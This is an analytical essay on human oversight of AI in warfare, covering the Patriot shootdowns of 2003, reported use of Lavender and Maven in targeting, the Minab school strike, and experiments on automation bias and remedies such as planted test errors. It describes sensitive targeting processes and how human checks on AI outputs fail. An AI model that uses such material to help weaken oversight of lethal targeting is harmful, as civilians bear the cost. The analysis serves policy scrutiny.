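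A commander who does not know the false-alarm rate can still reduce the risk by searching where almost nothing resembles a tank. In a desert with one lookalike per 100 square kilometres, even a 20% rate would produce an average of 0.04 false alarms in a 20-square-kilometre search. On farmland, an unknown rate comes close to the unpredictability that the Red Cross wants states to prohibit. The formula leaves out harm to civilians near a real tank, so a low result does not make an attack lawful.

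### The Bundestag opinion and the ministry's answer

In November 2026, the research service of the German parliament examined how much human control must remain after a weapon is launched. Nicole Gohlke, a Left Party member of the Bundestag, had requested the opinion, whose German title translates as "Human control in the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems". The service completed the 23-page text on 6 November, according to Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, and the press reported on it on 24 November. The opinion is legal analysis for members of parliament and does not bind the government.

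The researchers conclude that armed forces cannot at present comply with the law if they let software identify and select targets without human intervention. Monroy reports that they think algorithms lack the "contextual understanding" needed to decide whether a person or object has become a lawful target. They do not regard autonomous functions as unlawful in themselves, and they accept that less human involvement may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

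Defining the target and starting the operation therefore does not give a soldier enough control. Someone must also be able to intervene while the operation is under way, for example if civilians enter the danger area. Weapons that operate without a continuous data link, or lose it, pose "a special challenge" here (quoted in German in Ismar, *Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei „Kamikazedrohnen“*). Presse Augsburg's *Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei Bundeswehr-Kamikazedrohnen* reports that the opinion gives remote desert and the high seas as examples of the few places where using such weapons without a way to intervene might be lawful. The exposure estimate supports these exceptions, because both places contain few civilian objects.

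At least for populated areas, the opinion counts against Wood's view that a competent deployer can exercise all the necessary control before launch. Its implications for the German munitions are less certain. Gohlke said that anyone who orders large numbers of drones able to attack without a radio link knowingly accepts breaches of international law. Wiegold, who writes about German defence, objected that the study deals with lethal autonomous weapons in general and that the Bundeswehr's munitions look comparatively unproblematic by the study's standards.

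Much depends on how crews will use them. If an operator chooses a particular tank and the software merely keeps tracking it after the link drops, a person has selected the target, and the remaining risk is that something changes during the final approach. If the munition searches an area for anything that resembles a tank, the opinion's main objection applies. Natali Gbele, a specialist in international law at the University of Munich, sees a problem even in the first case, because much can change before the drone arrives.

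The defence ministry at first did not respond to the findings in detail and said only that it takes a human-centred approach to AI, according to the Bulgarian report *Бундестагът обезпокоен*. A spokesperson later told Bayerischer Rundfunk that the Bundeswehr does without fully autonomous weapons and that command of other AI weapons remains with people at every point ("lückenlos beim Menschen", as quoted in Head Topics' *Kamikazedrohnen*). In May, Deutschlandfunk's *Verteidigungsministerium legt Leitlinien für Nutzung Künstlicher Intelligenz in autonomen Waffensystemen vor* (2026) reported that the ministry's guidelines require that people be able to set and validate the rules of use.

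This answer does not explain how people stay in command at every point once a munition has lost its link. In a reply to parliament published on 16 November, the government had affirmed that forces must break off an attack at once if an enemy soldier surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and that the same law applies to drones as to other weapons. A crew that has lost its link can break off the attack only if the munition's own sensors detect the surrender. The ministry could settle much of the dispute by stating whether its munitions will search for targets without a link, and in what surroundings.

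### Two shootings in 2003

A communications link and a supervising crew do not make up for poorly set limits. During the invasion of Iraq, batteries of Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire interceptor missiles automatically. It defends a fixed area against a narrow set of targets under human supervision. Governments tend to worry less about defensive systems of this kind, and the Dutch position exempts existing ones.

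On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The British board of inquiry found in 2004 that the classification criteria were too broad. They limited the type of target, but a descending aircraft met them because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. Designers or commanders could have tailored the criteria to the threat from Iraq.

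Other safeguards also failed. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery lacked some of the identification codes it needed and was operating without its usual communications links to headquarters. Its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

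The second shooting came ten days later, although officers had tried to prevent it. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that units had put their launchers on standby but left the automatic firing mode on. On 2 April, a false ballistic missile track appeared, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system then fired without an order and destroyed an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. The standby order had prevented automatic firing only until it was lifted by an officer who apparently did not expect the missiles to launch.

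The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It said that the system operated largely automatically and that crews learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the board estimated that there were millions of encounters between batteries and friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could lead a battery to fire on one of those aircraft. If the system failed once in a million encounters, for example, two million encounters would produce two failures. The board recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training.

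## Human approval of targets proposed by software

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to judge an object their system had already classified as a missile. People who approve targets from a decision-support system usually have longer, and no weapon fires if they do nothing. But they too begin with the software's classification, and many never see the evidence behind it.

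### From raw data to a strike

Suppose an army is searching a city for rocket stores. Its software mistakenly flags a bakery because vans visit at night and a suspected fighter's phone often connects to the network there. The fighter has lent the phone to his brother, who works at the bakery.

| Step | What happens | What people see |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Drones, satellites and phone intercepts gather material on the whole district | Raw evidence, but only a small part of it |
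| Detection or scoring | Software flags the building as a probable rocket store | At most a score |
| Nomination | The building joins a list of proposed targets, with coordinates and a short justification | The machine's summary |
| Human check | An analyst accepts or rejects the proposal | The summary, and the raw evidence if the analyst opens it |
| Legal and collateral-damage review | Lawyers and specialists judge whether an attack would be lawful and how many civilians it would endanger | Mostly the target file, and recent images if someone asks for them |
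| Approval | A commander authorises the attack | A briefing |
| Strike | A crew launches the weapon | Live video from a drone, but often only coordinates for a cruise missile |
| Assessment | Analysts examine the damage | New raw evidence, after the attack |

Armed forces divide these steps differently and may repeat some of them. The analyst's check matters most, because an analyst who opens the drone video may see trays of bread. If the analyst reads only the summary, nobody later in the process has much reason to watch the video. A lawyer might correctly advise that a rocket store is a lawful target. A specialist might assume that a store is almost empty at night, when the bakers are in fact at work. The wrong label would therefore also distort the judgment of proportionality, and the commander would receive a file that several people had approved without checking the label.

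The damage assessment may not reveal the mistake either. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July 2026 CNN report by Cohen, describes how American forces assess damage in stages. The first two address basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A missile that destroyed the bakery would count as a success in the first two stages, because the bakery was the intended target.

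### Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what the public knows about human approval of software-proposed targets in Gaza comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. His investigation, *'Lavender'*, appeared in +972 Magazine and its sister outlet Local Call on 3 April 2024.

The officers described Lavender as a system for marking suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. They said the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists without having to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one officer said he normally gave each target "20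 seconds", just long enough to make sure the person was male. He said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". GZERO Media gave the system's known error rate as 10%.

The magazine also described two other systems, according to a summary in The Conversation. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and facilities rather than people, and reportedly generates targets "almost automatically". Where's Daddy? reportedly alerts the army when someone on Lavender's list returns home, often to their family. If so, the timing of an attack would affect how many civilians were nearby, and checking the person's identity would not address that risk.

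The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the central claim on the day the investigation appeared. It said that it does not use AI to identify "terrorist operatives" (The Washington Times, 2024). In its full statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. The IDF also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Four days later, IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets before operations (UPI, 2024).

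The two sides therefore agree that Lavender exists and that analysts use it when they prepare targets. The 37,000 names, the 20 seconds, the error rate and the sweeping approval rest on anonymous testimony, which the army has not confirmed. The army's denial does not settle whether officers examined targets independently, because a directive requiring them to do so does not show that busy officers complied. One officer's habit does not show what his colleagues did either. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems, but suggests that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

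### What 20 seconds can catch

If the reported figures are right, they allow a rough calculation of how much work the checks involved.

| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | Twenty analysts working eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | about 206 hours | 1.3 days |
| 2 minutes | about 1,230 hours | 8 days |
| 10 minutes | about 6,170 hours | 39 days |

Spending ten minutes on each person on the list would take thirty times as much work as the reported 20-second check, though ten minutes is still a short time to decide whether someone is a fighter. A hundred analysts could do that work in about eight days, although an army at war might need them elsewhere. The 20-second pace therefore depended on how many people the army assigned to checking and how soon it wanted to strike, as well as on the length of the list.

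With an error rate of 10%, the list would contain 3,700 wrong names. If reviewers caught one error in ten, they would remove 370 and leave about 3,330. That catch rate is an assumption, and it may be too high for the check the officer described, which was to confirm that the target was male. This check cannot catch a man whom the software has mistaken for a fighter, so it alone would catch one error in ten only if a tenth of the wrongly listed people were women. More time would help only if analysts used it to examine evidence that could show the software was wrong, such as the messages or phone records behind the score.

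The army may never have found some of the people on the list, or may have found them and decided not to attack. Nobody can work out how many deaths resulted from the 3,330 errors left on the list without knowing which names led to attacks. An attack on a family home may also kill people who were never on the list, whether or not the software was right about its target.

### Maven in the war with Iran

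American officials have said more about their own use of AI, though mostly about its speed. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had to search drone footage frame by frame. The data company Palantir makes its present form, the Maven Smart System. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies heavily on unnamed officials, reports that the software combines more than 150 data inputs and that commanders use it for everything from targeting to directing operations. Targeting has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven now comes between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews.

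The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. By 11 March the total had passed 5,500, according to Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after one month, but *The AI War on Iran* (Democracy Now!, 2026) reported an administration figure of 11,000 on the war's 32nd day. *AI at War* (Newsmax, 2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled into 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

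These figures count targets struck but do not show how many sites Maven proposed, how many of those sites people rejected, or how long the checks took. Planners can also prepare a list long before a war, so a strike every 90 seconds does not mean that someone spent only 90 seconds on each target.

People involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. In an interview that Democracy Now! replayed, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. If that person worked 80 hours, they spent an average of 2.4 minutes on each target. Sankar was promoting his company's product and did not say what the work included,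 but nobody can read a file, look at recent images and search for signs of civilians in 2.4 minutes. If his figure is right, either other people or the software did those checks, or they were not done.

In a video reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Cooper promised that humans would "always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, and said AI cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds. He told a Pentagon briefing on 16 April that "Humans are always in the loop in this process", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. He did not say what those people saw before deciding.

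The software may provide more than a list of coordinates. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who reviews such a draft has to find the flaws in an argument that may already sound complete. The article also cites Defense Department data according to which Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time. Analysts therefore cannot rely on its labels without checking them, although the figure covers only object recognition and does not mean that 40% of strikes hit the wrong thing.

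### The school in Minab

The best-documented failure of the campaign happened on its first day, when two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

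The American targeting database still listed the school building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The land had once belonged to a Guard naval compound, but a wall had separated the school from the base by about 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, and the school had its own website.

People had several chances to correct this. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the targeting database. Others reviewed the same building several more times without updating its entry. Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026), citing CNN, reports that before the war analysts updated the records of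 mobile and more threatening targets before those of fixed sites such as the school. Staff then entered the site into Maven with many others, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

Accounts of the warnings about outdated information differ. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag stale information, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's systems did carry alerts about outdated records, but that senior commanders went ahead anyway. Two of those sources cited "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Both accounts may be true, since the alerts may not have reached the people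 relying on Maven. CNN also reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. If most entries carried the same alert, it would have done little to draw attention to the school.

Another safeguard, review by staff who work to prevent civilian harm, had largely gone. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces had come to use several intelligence sources, consult teams that advise on the civilian surroundings, and confirm that a target is a lawful military objective before approving it. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team fell from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine, and officials could not say whether it would have raised enough doubt to stop the strike.

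Former military officers told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. The available evidence suggests they are probably right, because the false label came from a neglected database and not from an image recognition error. But this is poor reassurance about human oversight, because the people who approved the strike could have refused it but apparently did not know what the building was. Some of them seem to have assumed that the software would identify it. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote in a letter to Hegseth that the school had been on "lists of verified targets".

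The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had breached its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. According to Cohen, the Pentagon had not asked for the third stage of damage assessment by early July. An American official replied that the Pentagon's own inquiry was meant to replace that stage. The Pentagon had not published the inquiry by late October, and until it does, the account of what happened inside Centcom will depend mainly on anonymous sources.

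### Speed against scrutiny

The military argument for these tools is stronger than their record so far. Analysts have more footage and records than they can review. Software that searches this material could leave them more time for difficult cases and compare every building on a target list with recent images, which the staff responsible for Minab failed to do for years. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This is a sensible use of AI, because an analyst can dismiss a false warning in a few minutes, and a correct one may prevent an attack on a school.

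Whether time saved in preparation goes into checking depends on how many targets a force decides to attack:

**checking time per target = reviewers × hours each one works ÷ number of targets**

Suppose ten reviewers each work eight hours a day. They can spend two hours on each of 40 targets, but if software produces 1,000 targets a day, they have only 4.8 minutes for each. Spending two hours on each would require 250 reviewers. The staff savings that supporters claim would free enough people for such checks. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* repeats a claim that in exercises 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had required 2,000 people during the Iraq war. Moving a tenth of the other 1,980 to verification would provide nearly 200 reviewers. Centcom entered the war with one specialist in civilian harm, though it later restored a handful of the posts it had cut.

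Speed can also protect people. A battery about to fire rockets at a town may move or launch within minutes, and people may die if the decision to strike it is slow. This reason for speed does not apply to a building that has stood in one place for ten years. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, said in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding in combat, especially when a state has chosen to start the operation. The United States chose the date of the attack on Iran, so it could have allowed more time or begun with fewer targets. Its planners wanted to hit many sites at once to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That may justify striking quickly, but it does not explain why the records were so old.

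"Precision" can refer to the share of strikes that hit the wrong target or to the number that do. A force that makes 200 strikes with an error rate of 2% hits four wrong targets. If better software halves the error rate but the force makes 1,000 strikes, it hits ten. An official could truthfully report the lower error rate even though the number of wrong targets hit had more than doubled. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces are using these systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible, which suggests that the number of strikes will grow.

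There is little public evidence on the rate itself. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This comparison cannot separate Maven's effect from changes in the number of strikes or the rules for approving them, and the military keeps secret which strikes the software aided. The result counts against a confident claim that AI has made American strikes safer, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase.

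Shabibi also describes an attack in Syria during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed by mistake. If he was right, Maven's accurate detection led to a mistaken attack because the people who ordered it wrongly judged the vehicle to be a threat.

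The Pentagon could test the claims made for Maven if it kept the right records, including whether reviewers accepted each proposed target, how long they took and which raw evidence they opened. If the software frees time for better checks, reviewers should spend longer on each target and catch a larger share of the errors. If it improves precision, fewer civilians should die per strike than in strikes planned without it. A fair comparison would require similar targets, similar weapons, the same rules and equally thorough investigations of deaths. Independent analysts could also re-examine a random sample of accepted and rejected targets without knowing the original decisions. A low rejection rate could mean either that the proposed targets were sound or that reviewers were not checking them properly. Planting known errors in a training list would help to distinguish between the two.

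## Experiments on whether people catch machine errors

An army can test its reviewers by planting known errors in a training list and counting how many they catch. Psychologists have run similar experiments for decades. They give people a task along with machine advice that is sometimes wrong, and record whether people follow it.

### Two opposite errors

Automation bias can lead to an error of commission, such as approving a strike on a bakery mislabelled as a target, or an error of omission, in which nobody acts because the machine raised no alarm. Alberdi et al. (2009) give the example of a tool that highlights targets on a radar screen. An experienced operator may overlook a target that the tool missed, even though they would have spotted it without the tool.

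People with algorithm aversion reject a machine's output even when it is better than their own judgment. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

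To tell the two errors apart, researchers need to know the person's own answer before any advice, the machine's answer and the truth.

| Machine's advice | Person switches to the machine's answer | Person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |
| Right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |

The table applies only when the two answers differ, because someone who already agrees with the machine has no reason to switch. The machine must also be wrong in some trials and right in others, or a person who accepts everything could look like a perfect judge. The same person can make both errors on different items, so a low rate of automation bias does not imply a high rate of aversion.

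### From cockpits to target identification

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known early experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Participants flew a simulated aircraft, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Those without the computer did better at monitoring than those with it. People with the computer missed events that it failed to announce, and followed recommendations that contradicted both their training and accurate instruments. An aid may remove some human errors and introduce new ones. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites the researchers' complaint that "remarkably few" studies had checked whether such aids reduce errors.

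In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to estimate the risk posed by criminal defendants, with or without an algorithm's risk score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they were poor judges of both their own accuracy and the algorithm's. The scores also led them to raise their estimates for black defendants and lower them for white ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, cites this study as evidence that overseers can add their own errors and biases.

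Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn then tested 9,000 adults from nine countries on a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and then received advice. Those with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little more relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the best informed. Kahn and Horowitz compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

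### Cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

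Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by their wing taper, wing tips and tails, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then classified ten aircraft from partly obscured pictures, with ten or seven seconds for each. After most answers, either an AI or a human analyst suggested an identification, which was right or wrong at random. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In the control condition, they received no advice and moved on.

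| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Changed their answer when told the adviser was extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
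| Changed their answer when told the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The headline rates of 9.0% and 3.9% understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right and nobody could make the error. The model estimates cover only trials with wrong advice and adjust for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it. Their 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets. By these estimates, cadets fell for wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but still did so about one time in twelve, even though the pictures were clear enough for them to check.

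The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to trust. If about half of the public's 1,592 trials included correct advice, people declined to switch answers in 718 of roughly 800. A 90% refusal rate is implausible unless many of them had already answered correctly. The researchers concluded that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but they probably counted people who already had the right answer along with those who rejected good advice. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

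Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested, while this belief made little difference among the public. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible for a future officer, but in this experiment the label had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference to either group.

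Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that West Point's teaching about AI caused the gap between the cadets and the public. The public's practice score of 52% is about what guessing would produce with two possible answers, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for practice scores, but five practice pictures measure skill only roughly. The cadets were also mostly men, more likely to study science or engineering, and all at one American academy. They took the survey three years after the public did, by which time many people had seen chatbots make mistakes, though Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on such knowledge.

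The experiment also does not show how soldiers would behave in combat. The survey took about 12 minutes, and nobody was tired or afraid or had a commander waiting for an answer. The advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would tolerate in a fielded system, so the results do not show what cadets would do after months with software that was nearly always right. The experiment tested only errors of commission, because the machine never failed to give advice when an enemy was present.

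### Why reliable systems are hard to oversee

If an analyst reviews 50 proposed targets a day and 10% are wrong, the analyst faces about five errors daily and has good reason to keep checking. If only 0.1% are wrong, an error turns up about once in 20 working days. Checking then brings no visible benefit for weeks, so the analyst learns to check less. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that relying on AI can erode the expertise they need to recognise a mistake.

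Experiments support this account. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) summarises an experiment in which participants chose which targets to engage. A reliable aid made them faster, but when it failed, their decisions worsened more than those of people with a less reliable aid. The decline was greater when the aid recommended a decision than when it only supplied information, which is a reason to be cautious about software that ranks targets or drafts legal justifications.

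Results can improve even when oversight gets worse. Suppose software is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so 3% of cases end in an uncaught error. If better software is wrong in only 1% of cases, that rate falls to 0.8%, even if reviewers become complacent and catch only 20% of the errors. The danger is that a ministry will assume reviewers still catch 70%, or will allow many more strikes because the software is so good.

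Research suggests that people also override correct machine advice. A 2025 paper by Tobias Rieger, Linda Onnasch and colleagues examines why people often perform below their best with very reliable decision support. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which draws on that paper, attributes much of the loss to people overriding correct advice because they want to contribute something, underestimate how good the system is, and trust human judgment more. It cites a study of lung cancer scans in which experienced radiologists diagnosed about 60% of cases correctly and an AI system about 80%. Radiologists with AI help tend to do better than radiologists alone but worse than the AI alone.

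*Leaving money on the table* (2025) compared how well 127 participants detected signals, with and without an aid, against the best possible use of the aid's advice. Participants always fell short of that standard, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable or the task was hardest. They did not increase their reliance on the aid enough as it improved.

So the older explanation, that people stop looking for rare errors, is incomplete. Overseers who cannot tell which outputs are wrong may approve everything or reject the wrong items. Suppose that ten of 1,000 proposed targets are mistakes, and that an analyst who checks each target independently judges it correctly 80% of the time. On average, the analyst would reject eight of the ten mistakes, but also 198 of the 990 genuine targets. Measured by accuracy alone, the review would make the list less accurate, because the number of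 errors would rise from 10 to 200 (two mistakes approved and 198 genuine targets rejected).

But bombing a bakery is worse than rejecting a rocket store, and the analyst has cut the number of wrongful attacks from ten to two. An army therefore cannot use studies that count all errors alike to judge whether its reviewers intervene too much. The army could also have someone else examine the 206 rejected targets more closely, which is far less work than rechecking all 1,000.

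### Remedies

Training has the best direct evidence, though it is only a partial solution. In a simulated cockpit experiment, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias, and those participants made fewer errors of commission but no fewer errors of omission. The content of the training also seems to matter. In an experiment on hiring, people who received information about system errors checked the software's output more thoroughly, while people who were reminded of their own responsibility did not. This favours showing soldiers how their particular software fails over reminding them that they are accountable. Long training does not guarantee that people avoid the bias, since CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that interfaces contribute to it even among pilots. Researchers quoted in Ohio State News' *How AI support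 can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) warn that good AI performance and brief training are not enough.

Explanations of a machine's advice have helped reviewers catch errors less than many designers hoped, and a plausible reason can make a wrong answer more convincing. Gaube and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing job candidates in which explanations did not reduce the harm done by incorrect advice, and another in which physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited from explanations when the advice was correct. Explaining what the system does badly is more promising. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* that people controlling a changing process did better with the AI when they knew its weaknesses. A drone operator would probably benefit more from knowing that a model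 confuses bulldozers with tanks than from seeing a turret highlighted as the reason for an identification.

Showing a machine's confidence in each output can direct attention to doubtful cases, which an overall reliability figure cannot do. In one experiment, researchers told participants that an aid was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, or told them nothing about its reliability. Only those who believed it was perfect followed it consistently. The others trusted their own judgment, which was worse, and did less well than the aid. In-Mind recommends marking each output as low, medium or high confidence, because people struggle to use percentages.

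Directing reviewers to low-confidence outputs works only if the errors cluster there. Suppose that 1,000 outputs contain ten errors, and eight of them are among the 100 outputs with the lowest scores. A reviewer who checks only those 100 can spend ten times as long on each as one who checks all 1,000 in the same total time. But if the software assigns high confidence to its errors, for example because it has learned to associate mud with tanks, the scores direct the reviewer's attention away from them.

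Overseers seem to want this kind of help. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check everything and found it frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and did not measure how many errors people caught, so they are better evidence that people like selective checking than that it works.

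The same cockpit experiment from 2000 gives little support for adding a second reviewer as a safeguard. Pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the computer did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Two people looking at the same screen lack the same information, and each may rely on the other. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, because neither might take responsibility. An army would do better to give the second analyst the raw evidence and withhold both the software's label and the first analyst's verdict, although the cockpit result is not evidence for or against that design.

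Making people decide before they see the machine's answer should protect their independent judgment, and Sterz and colleagues' evidence on time to think supports this. It also creates a record of disagreements. In the West Point experiment everyone decided first, and some still abandoned correct answers for wrong ones. No group saw the advice immediately, so the results do not show how much deciding first helped. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias*, propose related tools that add deliberate friction, but they argue mainly from ethics rather than measured catch rates. Deciding first also takes time, so an analyst who has to study each building before seeing the label loses much of the speed for which the army bought the software.

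Planting test errors among a machine's proposals addresses the problem that real errors are rare. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans, which keeps screeners searching and shows how many they find. Lyell and Coiera found that people make fewer errors with an aid of varying accuracy, which indirectly supports planting errors in target lists. If an army adds 20 known errors to every 1,000 proposals, reviewers meet one about every 50 items instead of once in a thousand. The army can also estimate the reviewers' catch rate, which it could not otherwise measure. If they catch 14 of the 20, the rate is about 70%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 46% and 88%.

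The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests. The army also needs a reliable way to remove the planted errors before anyone plans a strike. For both reasons, it is safer to start with exercises than with live operations.

### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued from the experimental record that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that such policies demand. He concluded that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt without fixing them. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, and when something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the agency and the supplier. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm,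 provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting it.

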